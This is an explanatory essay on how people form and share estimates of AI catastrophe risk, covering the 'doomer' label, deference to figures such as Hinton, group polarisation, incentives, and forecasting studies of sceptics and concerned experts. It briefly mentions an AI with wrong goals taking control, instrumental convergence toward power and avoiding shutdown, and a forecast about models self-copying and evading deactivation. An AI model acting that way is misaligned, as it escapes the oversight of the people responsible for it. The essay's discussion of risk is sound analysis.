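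Some critics reject both camps. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. They consider these schools harmful and think they underlie much of the AI debate. Marc Andreessen, the investor with "p(Doom) = 0" in his profile, also adopted that label. Other groups have adopted names meant to insult them. The Daily Mail coined "suffragette" in 1906 to mock militant campaigners for women's votes, and the campaigners began using it themselves.

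### Whether a label turns a belief into a trait

Opponents of the word "doomer" worry that it makes people less willing to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 40% has made a judgement that she could revise next week. But if she is known as a doomer, the word describes the kind of person she is, and if her estimate fell to 5% she would have to stop being one, perhaps in front of her friends. The investor Paul Graham made a general version of this argument in his 2009 essay *Keep Your Identity Small*. He thought that people could not argue productively about anything that had become part of their identity, and should therefore let as little as possible into it.

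Experiments support part of the argument. Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman, in *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers* (1999), told some young children that a girl called Rose ate carrots whenever she could, and told others that she was a carrot-eater. The children who heard the noun were more confident that she would keep eating carrots, even if circumstances made it harder. In 2004 Gregory Walton and Mahzarin Banaji found that adults rated their own tastes as stronger and more stable after describing them with nouns.

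Describing someone with a noun can make their preference seem more permanent, both to other people and to them. But no participants in these studies had to respond to new evidence, so the studies do not show that calling people doomers makes them worse at doing so.

The label is also vague. One opponent of the word had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking people at a party. "AI pessimist" would be less insulting, although it still names a kind of person. "People who put the risk above 80%" is longer but makes their belief clear.

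### Similar numbers, opposite conduct

Which camp a person belongs to depends on more than their estimate. Dario Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10% to 20%. But Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most powerful AI systems, while Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

To decide whether to work at an AI company, a person needs to compare two conditional probabilities, P(doom | I work there) and P(doom | I do not). Their overall p(doom) does not settle the question. Suppose two researchers each think the risk would be 20% if they didn't join. One expects her safety work to lower it to 19.999%. The other expects that his joining would speed up the race between companies and raise it to 20.001%. She should take the job and he should refuse it, even though their estimates of the risk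 are almost identical.

Anthropic has long made the first researcher's argument on a larger scale, saying that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers at the frontier who care about safety. Its critics reply that another strong competitor makes everybody hurry.

This disagreement became much more public when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. Lambert thinks many employees of the leading companies hold views similar to Coxon's, though he is not sure they are a majority. In October Yoshua Bengio published an essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking people who already shared his concern to act differently.

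Some of the reaction looked like conflict between groups. According to Lambert, many factions scapegoated Coxon, picking over details of his social media account and personal matters. Lambert defended Coxon's sincerity, but also passed on his friends' view that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic "operate with a religious energy". That view generalises about people based on their employer, regardless of their p(doom).

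Quitting or staying fits Hobolt's second condition much better than stating a p(doom). There are only two options, colleagues can see which one a person chose, and reversing the choice is embarrassing. Someone whose estimate drifts from 15% to 8% need not tell anyone. So it would not be surprising if camps formed around where people are willing to work, but it is too early to say that they have. There seem to be no data on whether people who quit feel kinship with one another, or whether those who stay see them as the other side. Hubinger's support for Coxon suggests that at least one person who stayed does not.

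### More than two sides

People in AI safety disagreed about strategy well before 2026. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven broadly accepted the usual story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes control, and two argued against it. Seven emphasised regulation, but two others were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development, and one opposed that. When McLean asked what mistakes the movement had made, some named its support for the leading AI companies and others named its campaigning for a pause.

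One of the 17, Nora Belrose, put the chance of an AI takeover at around 1%. She worried more about AI making wealth and power permanently unequal, which she put at about 5%, and she wanted more open-source AI as a remedy. Someone sorting people by their fear of a takeover would probably put her with the accelerationists.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suggested a different dividing line, with the companies trying to build human-level AI on one side and "everyone else" on the other. She thought this would be less polarising than setting the public against technology or business. This division would also put Amodei on the opposite side from Hinton, despite their similar estimates.

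McLean did not choose a representative sample, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews probably make the field look less pessimistic than it was. The counts are also minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. They still show that "AI safety" covered more than one set of opinions.

Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about another supposed pair of camps, people who worry about present harms such as biased algorithms and people who worry about losing control of future systems. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter that called for pausing the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. Researchers concerned with present harms objected that the letter drew attention away from damage the industry was already doing. But both sides want stronger regulation, and both doubt that technology companies take responsibility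 seriously.

Bristow and colleagues also list nine questions that divide people, including whether open-source models are dangerous and whether AI companies have too much power for a democracy. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 2⁹ = 512 sets of answers. Two camps would describe people well only if the answers to most of the questions were correlated. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how strong the correlation is.

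Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found two clusters, one of people who see AI as a tool that humans can control and one of people who see it as an agent that humans may be unable to control. Experts within each cluster can still disagree about pauses, open-source software or where to work. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that majority must include many who would never call themselves doomers.

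Researchers also differ in what they worry about most. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence as their greatest worry. This figure doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is, because someone could put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is certain to be a problem this year.

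### How strongly people identify with the camps

A search of the research literature found no study that measures how strongly people identify as doomers, accelerationists or members of any other p(doom) camp. Field writes that the online debate has begun to turn "tribal", with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults, but Field's survey measured experts' beliefs, not which side they feel they belong to.

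The closest study is in Monik's thesis. Monik and Michał Parzuchowski asked 342 students at a Polish university how strongly they identified with supporters of AI development, and whether they would accept an imaginary chatbot with humanlike mental abilities. A statistical model based on age, personality and similar traits explained about 14% of the variation in acceptance. Adding identification with AI supporters and with humanity as a whole raised this to 31%.

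That is a large improvement, but some of it may come from how the researchers measured acceptance. Their questions included whether people would back government funding for the chatbot or join protests against it, and anyone who identifies with supporters of AI is likely to answer both in the chatbot's favour. The study also cannot show whether the identity produced the attitude or the attitude came first.

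In a second study, 405 people recruited online had to classify themselves as supporters or opponents of AI development. Those who identified more strongly as supporters were more accepting of the chatbot, and those who identified more strongly as opponents were less accepting. Because participants had to choose one, the study cannot show how many would have chosen neither. Supporting AI development is also not the same as having a low p(doom), as Amodei's case shows.

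Researchers could adapt the five statements from the Brexit study and ask people, for example, whether criticism of those who expect an AI catastrophe feels like a personal insult. They would need to offer "neither" as an answer. They should also avoid the word "doomer", since some of the people who identify most strongly with that camp may dislike its name the most.

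## How groups shape the estimates of their members

Members of a camp can have similar p(doom)s because people with a certain estimate are more likely to join (selection) or because joining changes their estimates (influence). Selection alone can create a very large gap between a group's estimates and everyone else's.

Suppose that of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 put p(doom) at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, for a mean of 4.8%. Half of the first group and 1% of the second then take jobs in AI safety. The 59 people who move have a mean estimate of about 26%, while the mean among those who stay falls to 3.5%. Nobody has changed their estimate, but the mean among those who moved is now about seven times the mean among those who stayed.

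People leaving can have the same effect. If the nine people who estimate 2% lose interest and leave the field, the mean estimate in safety rises to 30%. Someone who surveyed the field before and after they left might conclude that working there makes people more worried.

To measure how much a group influences its members' estimates, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they joined, follow them for several years, including those who left, and compare them with similar people who never joined. The comparison is needed because news about AI can change the estimates of members and non-members alike. Nobody seems to have published such a study of p(doom).

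The available surveys mix the effects of selection and influence. In February 2026, 59 people at a small meeting for leaders in existential-risk work estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, compared with 5% and 14.4% in the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which covered only AI. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with certain ideas, given them memos by prominent members to read, and then presented their answers as the view of the field's leaders. Inviting people who already agree is selection, and giving them memos before a poll could be influence. One person behind the survey accepted that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic did, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

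Sceptical groups select their members too. When superforecasters gave much lower estimates than AI experts, some people pointed out that anyone with a low estimate had little reason to become an AI safety researcher. A forum commenter replied that forecasters who thought the risk was above 1% might already have left forecasting to work on AI safety. Another commenter, responding to Clarke's (2022) *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, compared AI experts to philosophers of religion. About 70% of philosophers of religion lean towards believing in God, compared with 16% of all philosophers in the same survey. They know the arguments better than other philosophers do, but believers are also more likely to take up the subject.

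Colleagues can influence each other's estimates without distorting them, because they also learn from each other. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have reasons to gain power and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such ideas. If some of them joined a safety group, heard the argument and found it convincing, their estimates would change because the group had given them a reason.

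### Geoffrey Hinton's two numbers

People also defer to others, changing their estimates simply because other people disagree with them. Deference accounts for the gap between Hinton's two estimates of June 2024, which were over 50% on his own reasoning and 10% to 20% after allowing for other people's views. At a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, he said of the higher figure, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less".

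That is a big adjustment. If the people he knew gave 5% on average, moving from 50% to 15% means giving his own view a weight of only about 22%, since 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5 ≈ 15. (Hinton did not describe any formula, and probably didn't use one.)

Someone collecting the views of many experts should use Hinton's independent impression of over 50%, because his lower figure of 10% to 20% already includes other experts' opinions and using it would count them twice. The lower figure is better for someone who asks only Hinton.

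People who quote Hinton often give only one of his two figures. TechSpot reported only the 10% to 20%, which Hinton called "just a wild guess". The notes for a video, *Sources for “You have no idea how terrified AI scientists actually are”*, quote only the figure above 50%. On the forum page *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?*, one commenter calls him "the ultimate appeal-to-authority", useful against people who dismiss the subject as disreputable. But anyone who accepts 10% to 20% on Hinton's authority is largely accepting the opinions of his acquaintances. If those acquaintances then move towards his figure because a Nobel laureate said it, they are deferring to their own earlier opinions.

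Hinton's more recent remarks make it doubtful that he means the figure as a careful average. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% did not seem unreasonable and 1% would be silly, but that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that a month later he told *The Guardian* he was not predicting anything. He said he gave a number to show that the danger was serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning.

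### Counting one opinion several times

Suppose three friends privately put p(doom) at 2%, 10% and 60%. After talking it over, they decide that none of them knows more than the others, and all adopt the mean, 24%. A newcomer asks each of them and hears 24% three times. If she takes these for three independent judgements, the question will look almost settled to her. But the friends' own impressions differ by a factor of 30, so their average is very rough, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

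In this case the newcomer is overconfident, but 24% is still the correct average. Copying can also distort the average. Suppose her own estimate is 5% and three people tell her 60%, but two of them got the figure from the third. If she gives all four opinions equal weight, she will move to 46%. If she knew about the copying, she would average only her own opinion and the third person's, and move to about 33%.

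The statistician Morris DeGroot described a general version of the friends' method in *Reaching a Consensus* (1974). In each round, every person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of everybody's current estimates:

new estimate of person *i* = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ × (current estimate of person *j*)

The sum runs over everyone in the group. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is how much person *i* trusts person *j*, and each person's weights add up to 1. The three friends gave everyone a weight of one third, so they agreed after one round.

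Unequal trust gives a different result. Suppose the friend at 60% is a famous researcher. The other two each give half the weight to her estimate and half to their own, while she gives 80% to her own and 10% to each of theirs. If they keep averaging, all three settle at about 45%. Her initial estimate has a weight of five sevenths in that figure, and each of the others' has a weight of one seventh. The group's estimate has nearly doubled from 24%, although nobody has offered a new fact or argument.

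In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel called people's failure to account for this kind of repetition "persuasion bias". In each round the friends treat what they hear as new information, although part of it is their own earlier opinion being repeated back to them.

Clarke suspected that something similar was happening in AI safety. Few people who reported AI timelines seemed to have worked them out themselves, and everything the community knew about the question might come from the same ten or so people. People could then become too sure of the answer because they kept hearing it, and those who talked to each other most could converge for no good reason. Clarke suggested that people say whose view they are adopting when they give a date, and thought the same habit would improve discussions of p(doom).

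One commenter remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach some milestone. When asked why, they said they had heard it from smart people. The commenter talked to a couple of those smart people, who had also heard it from smart people, and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis was probably well worth deferring to, but the dozen people's agreement added little evidence beyond his opinion.

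Another commenter argued that people defer even when they think they are judging an argument. Someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may accept the reasons mainly because they admire the speaker, who may also have left out the counterarguments. A third described "anti-deference", in which a community treats an unpopular outsider's scepticism as a reason to believe the opposite.

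### When deference helps

In principle, averaging many people's estimates cancels out some of their individual mistakes. How much it helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If *n* people are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent people. With no correlation, fifty people are worth fifty. With a correlation of 0.5, which people might easily reach by reading the same blogs, fifty are worth about two.

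Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that whether seeing other people's estimates makes a group more accurate depends on how its members are connected. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer, which improved the average only if that answer pulled it towards the truth.

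Calorie estimates can be checked against a known answer, so the researchers could tell whether deference had helped. Nobody can do that yet for p(doom). Deferring still makes sense for someone who has spent an afternoon on a question that others have studied for years, if those people disagree in informative ways and report their independent impressions. It makes much less sense if they have all been averaging their estimates with each other's.

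### Whom people say they defer to

Clarke followed up the essay with a survey in October 2022, in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023) reports in *Deference on AI timelines* that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecasting report. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers.

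These names may represent fewer separate opinions than they seem to. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in a single cluster because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Some people who named less famous sources may also have been deferring indirectly to Cotra or Yudkowsky.

But the results were more varied than Clarke expected, and more people relied on their own reasoning. Clarke thought this might be partly because people think it is cool to have their own view, and a commenter suggested that the survey really measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Anyone could respond, so the sample probably doesn't represent forum users, let alone people who work in AI safety. The survey was also about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe, and there seems to be no equivalent survey for p(doom). In a later project, people with high and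 low estimates argued about AI risk, and their peers' views did turn out to be a crux.

### Why discussion can push a group further

In DeGroot's model, nobody can finish outside the range of opinions the group started with. If five people with estimates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% trust each other equally, they all finish at 30%. But in real groups, when most members lean one way before a discussion, they tend to lean more strongly that way afterwards, which psychologists call group polarisation.

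In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that discussion strengthened French students' good opinion of President de Gaulle and their slightly poor opinion of Americans. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie gathered about 60 people in Colorado, in small groups from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing an international treaty on global warming, the Boulder groups favoured it more and the Colorado Springs groups favoured it less. People within each group also disagreed with each other less than before.

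Psychologists have two main explanations for why members of a group that leans towards worry become more worried. One is that they mostly hear arguments for worry, including some new to them. The other is that people want to compare well with the rest of the group, so when they learn that everyone else is worried too, they become a little more worried themselves.

A group can be right to move past the average of its members' estimates when they hear new arguments. Suppose three people start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then discovers a different piece of evidence that is twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe than if it won't, so each moves to odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. When they meet and share what they know, the evidence multiplies the original odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, giving odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, well above any of their earlier estimates. But if all three had read the same essay,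 they would have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 18%.

When a safety group's estimates rise after a weekend retreat, its members may have pooled their knowledge, or they may have pushed one another toward a more extreme view. The same is true of engineers who become more certain over lunch that the danger is silly. An outsider who saw only the numbers could not tell which had happened. No experiment on group polarisation seems to have used p(doom).

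### The cost of disagreeing with friends

In February 2023 a visitor to Berkeley asked people there, most of them involved in AI alignment, which opinions they found hard to express. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, talked casually with about 30, and wrote short vignettes about the experiences of around ten, using invented names. Some of the stories seemed typical and others surprising, so the vignettes cannot show how common these experiences were. Some of the people had changed their minds by the time the vignettes came out.

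"Fang" wanted to ask whether effective altruism was harmful, and whether work on AI alignment had done more harm than good. But most of his friends and colleagues belonged to the movement, and he feared they would keep only superficial contact with him if he left. He noticed himself flinching from the question and was trying to make friends elsewhere so he could think about it more clearly.

"Brabantio", a young alignment researcher, kept quiet about AI policy because giving an opinion felt like declaring loyalty to a whole set of ideas, some of which he rejected or had never heard of. "Taurus" had doubts about Anthropic's deal with Google but did not raise them with friends at the company, because he worried they would wonder whose side he was on and thought he might apply for a job there. "Aaron", who had once helped to run a local effective altruism group, regretted steering open-sounding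 discussions towards conclusions already filled in on templates from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports such groups. Brabantio and Aaron no longer stood by their accounts when the vignettes appeared.

Only a few of the vignettes deal directly with doom, and not all of them point towards higher estimates. "Romeo", who had come to Berkeley for an AI safety programme, felt that he had finally found people who took the end of the world seriously, which sounds like selection. "Antony" found that his mind clouded over whenever he considered a very high p(doom), and he feared how he would feel if he thought it through. "Ajax" imagined everyone he loved dead, because he believed wishful thinking would otherwise distort his judgement.

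People risk more by disagreeing when their colleagues are also their friends. A reader who had made several working visits to Berkeley wrote that at almost every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office as he did. In such a place, somebody whose p(doom) drops from 40% to 2% might have to rethink a job, a research project and most of a social life at the same time. People may be slow to reach a conclusion like that even if nobody threatens them.

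Fear of outsiders' opinions can instead push stated estimates down. One respondent to an anonymous 2020 survey of AI safety and strategy researchers felt uneasy about giving honest probabilities in case they made the community look weird, but gave them anyway. According to 凤凰网, Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to sound reasonable, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, some people's public estimates are lower than their real ones.

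### Avoiding the subject

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he "actively" resisted thinking about the subject. He was worried that it would force moral responsibilities on him, which is a reason for avoiding a high estimate that doesn't involve friends or employers. He asks whether, if he came to believe that there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it.

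He compares this to his reaction years earlier when someone told him that nobody could read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* without becoming a vegetarian. He never read it, and went on eating meat with only slight discomfort. Later he cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found that he also cared more about animals. He apparently found the argument easier to take seriously once he had less to lose from it.

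Other people also helped persuade him to look into AI risk. He knew that many intelligent people were more worried than he was. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced that he was moving into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on the problem. Another mathematician gave him Yudkowsky and Soares's book at a conference dinner, and he finished it within a day. He now says his former arguments against the risk are the kind that make people who have studied it roll their eyes.

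Gowers had a motive to keep his estimate low, and later had a group of colleagues who took the danger seriously. Neither shows what the right estimate is, and he says he is far too uncertain to argue for one. His essay is also one person's memory of his own motives. But it helps correct the idea that only worried people have psychological reasons for what they believe.

### Money on both sides

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI industry, so fear of AI could cost his company a great deal. According to 凤凰网, he said in September 2026 that he loved Geoffrey Hinton but hated his predictions, and that a number was not scientific just because a scientist had said it. Huang's point is reasonable despite his financial motive, and Hinton himself says that nobody knows how to calculate the risk.

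AI safety researchers have incentives too. In a forum argument about why these researchers give higher estimates than superforecasters, one person said that the researchers' job security and status depend entirely on the risk being high. Another found this baffling, because anybody who wanted to be rich and famous could choose from at least a thousand better careers. Both could be right. Money is a poor explanation for why people enter the field, but once they depend on it for their income and reputation, they could be slower to lower their estimates.

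Funding can also affect research on the estimates. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that some AI researchers thought the AI Impacts survey was biased towards alarm, and noted that Open Philanthropy and other organisations that promote effective altruism had partly funded AI Impacts. The funders did not answer the survey, but the people who run a survey choose its questions, and the differences in wording described earlier show that this can affect the answers. Readers can check the questions themselves, which is more useful than guessing at motives.

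People have also accused AI companies of profiting from high estimates, including Evan Hubinger's. His came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Frightening claims may make a product sound powerful, but he also admitted that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence, which seems likely to put investors off.

Paul Christiano's estimate is also hard to explain by financial interests alone. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, yet he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. Constantin also quotes him saying of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". Incentives probably affect some people's estimates, but they are a poor guide to any particular person's. Almost everyone who knows enough to have an informed opinion has some stake in the answer.

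### What members think other members believe

A person who wants to defer to their community can be wrong about what its members think. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, asking for their own views and their guesses about the community's views. They ran a similar survey of about 250 effective altruists.

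Most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also expected other researchers to be gloomier than they were about making real progress on alignment before AGI arrived. The effective altruists rated AI risk as a promising cause, at 3.84 on a scale from 1 to 5, but predicted that the community would rate it at 4.43. In all three cases, people overestimated how far their community leaned towards a view associated with it.

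The researchers were much better at predicting which lines of alignment research their colleagues favoured, perhaps because they can see what everyone works on. Berg and colleagues recruited people through posts on two forums, and one reader suspected the respondents were more junior than the field as a whole. The team replied that about 80% of the alignment researchers had funding for their work.

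Their questions did not cover p(doom), but a smaller survey from 2021 provides some evidence. One forum writer had claimed that more than 80% of safety researchers at leading organisations would put the existential risk from AI above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from five such organisations who answered the survey, 11 (58%) gave an estimate above 10%. With so few answers, the true share could easily be much higher or lower.

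Mistakes like these matter when people defer to one another. If a newcomer privately thinks 10% and believes that everyone around her thinks 50%, she may move to 30%. If her colleagues also privately think 10% and each makes the same mistake about the others, they could all end up at 30% by deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist.

People in the field were still unsure of each other's views in June 2026. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward started the polls in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026) because the people they talked to had very different impressions of where the alignment community stood. A survey could test how well people know each other's p(doom) estimates with two questions, asking respondents for their own estimate and their guess at the median.

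## What happened when people with high and low estimates argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with high and low p(doom)s discuss their disagreement, first in a tournament with 169 people and then in a project with 22. The two sides didn't persuade each other much either time. If their estimates differed only because they had heard different arguments, enough discussion should have brought them together.

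### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the likelihood of disasters, explained their reasoning and had incentives to share their most persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

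Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. People who followed Bayes' rule perfectly would normally have changed their views, because a well-informed person's disagreement is itself evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about distant dates, whose answers would not be known soon. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and overestimated how high other participants' long-term forecasts would be.

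That contrast between short-term and long-term forecasts could have an explanation other than bias. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people has good reason to make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

Critics of the tournament had simpler explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had argued his own side badly. He said he had spent so long on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances in AI were mostly hype.

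### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed a follow-up study partly to test these criticisms. They described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in December 2025. The study used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

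They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, choosing people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. They also sought 11 people with estimates above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and found AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The two groups therefore differed in training, occupation and social circle as well as in p(doom).

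In April and May 2023 the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a call with a member of the other group, usually with a moderator. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics had extra reading, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges on the forum became combative.

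Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this more narrowly than most people do, as either extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which people live comfortably under AI systems they can never overrule would not count.

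| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. Little of that fall was due to the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments were responding to AI risk, shortly after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant moved some of their probability to a takeover that people would survive. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. At the end, the most worried sceptic still had a lower estimate than the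 least worried member of the concerned group.

### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses about why the disagreement lasted. One was that participants had not engaged with the other side's arguments or had not understood them. In a survey at the end, the researchers asked each person for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments the sceptics gave for their own view with those the concerned group gave for the sceptics' view.

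The two groups listed similar arguments. Both said the best arguments for low risk were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For high risk, both mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and the pressure on developers to be incautious. The researchers call this moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, which seems about right.

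However, one commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side left out the first point on that side's list, that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right. This matters because an estimate can rise or fall depending on which outcome is broken into stages, as with Carlsmith's six steps. The sceptics seem to have understood the individual arguments for danger better than how the other side combined them.

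Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them. Most people on each side were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group.

### Events that would change their minds

Another hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For each of the most promising ones, every participant estimated how likely the event was by 2030 and what their estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened.

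The researchers give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These numbers are consistent because her present estimate is the average of her two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each is:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%

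The same rule means that a sceptic cannot consistently expect to become much more worried. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to it ever rising to 1%, since 0.10 × 1% is already 0.1%.

The crux that would bring the two groups' estimates closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". The median sceptic saw a 1% chance of this and would raise their estimate of catastrophe risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant saw a 25% chance. For a typical pair from opposite groups, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only about 5%.

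The other 95% may still have something to do with near-term events, because the researchers asked about events one at a time, and several surprises together might change people's minds much more. Two people can also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a minor incident that only technically counts.

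Six of the questions would not have changed the median person's estimate in either group. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year, whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether one American party would become twice as likely as the other to see AI as a top priority.

### What people would learn from their peers

For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was about the opinions of people who already agreed with them.

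| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Will the median superforecaster from the tournament put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates have halved? |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 5% | 20% |
| Their estimate of catastrophe if yes | 1% | 6% |
| Their estimate of catastrophe if no | 0.02% | 32% |

The figures are medians, so they may not fit together exactly, as Alice's do. The median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if the alignment researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters changed their minds, but less than if the researchers did. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that both groups trust authorities similar to themselves much more than those similar to the other side.

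That conclusion may be too strong, because each question was about one group moving towards the other. A sceptic at 0.1% already thinks the alignment researchers are far too worried, so they would learn little from hearing that three of those researchers had become half as worried. Similarly, a concerned participant already thinks the superforecasters are too relaxed. A fairer test would ask a sceptic how they would respond to the same change, such as a doubling of estimates, first among superforecasters and then among alignment researchers.

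Peers' opinions may matter to people because they want to fit in, or because they think people whose judgement they trust would change their minds only after learning something important. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely, but their study can't distinguish between them. A new study could give all participants the peers' new evidence but tell only half of them that the peers had changed their minds. If social pressure matters, that half should change their estimates more, although some might do so because they reasonably treat their peers' reading of the evidence as further evidence.

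### The next thousand years

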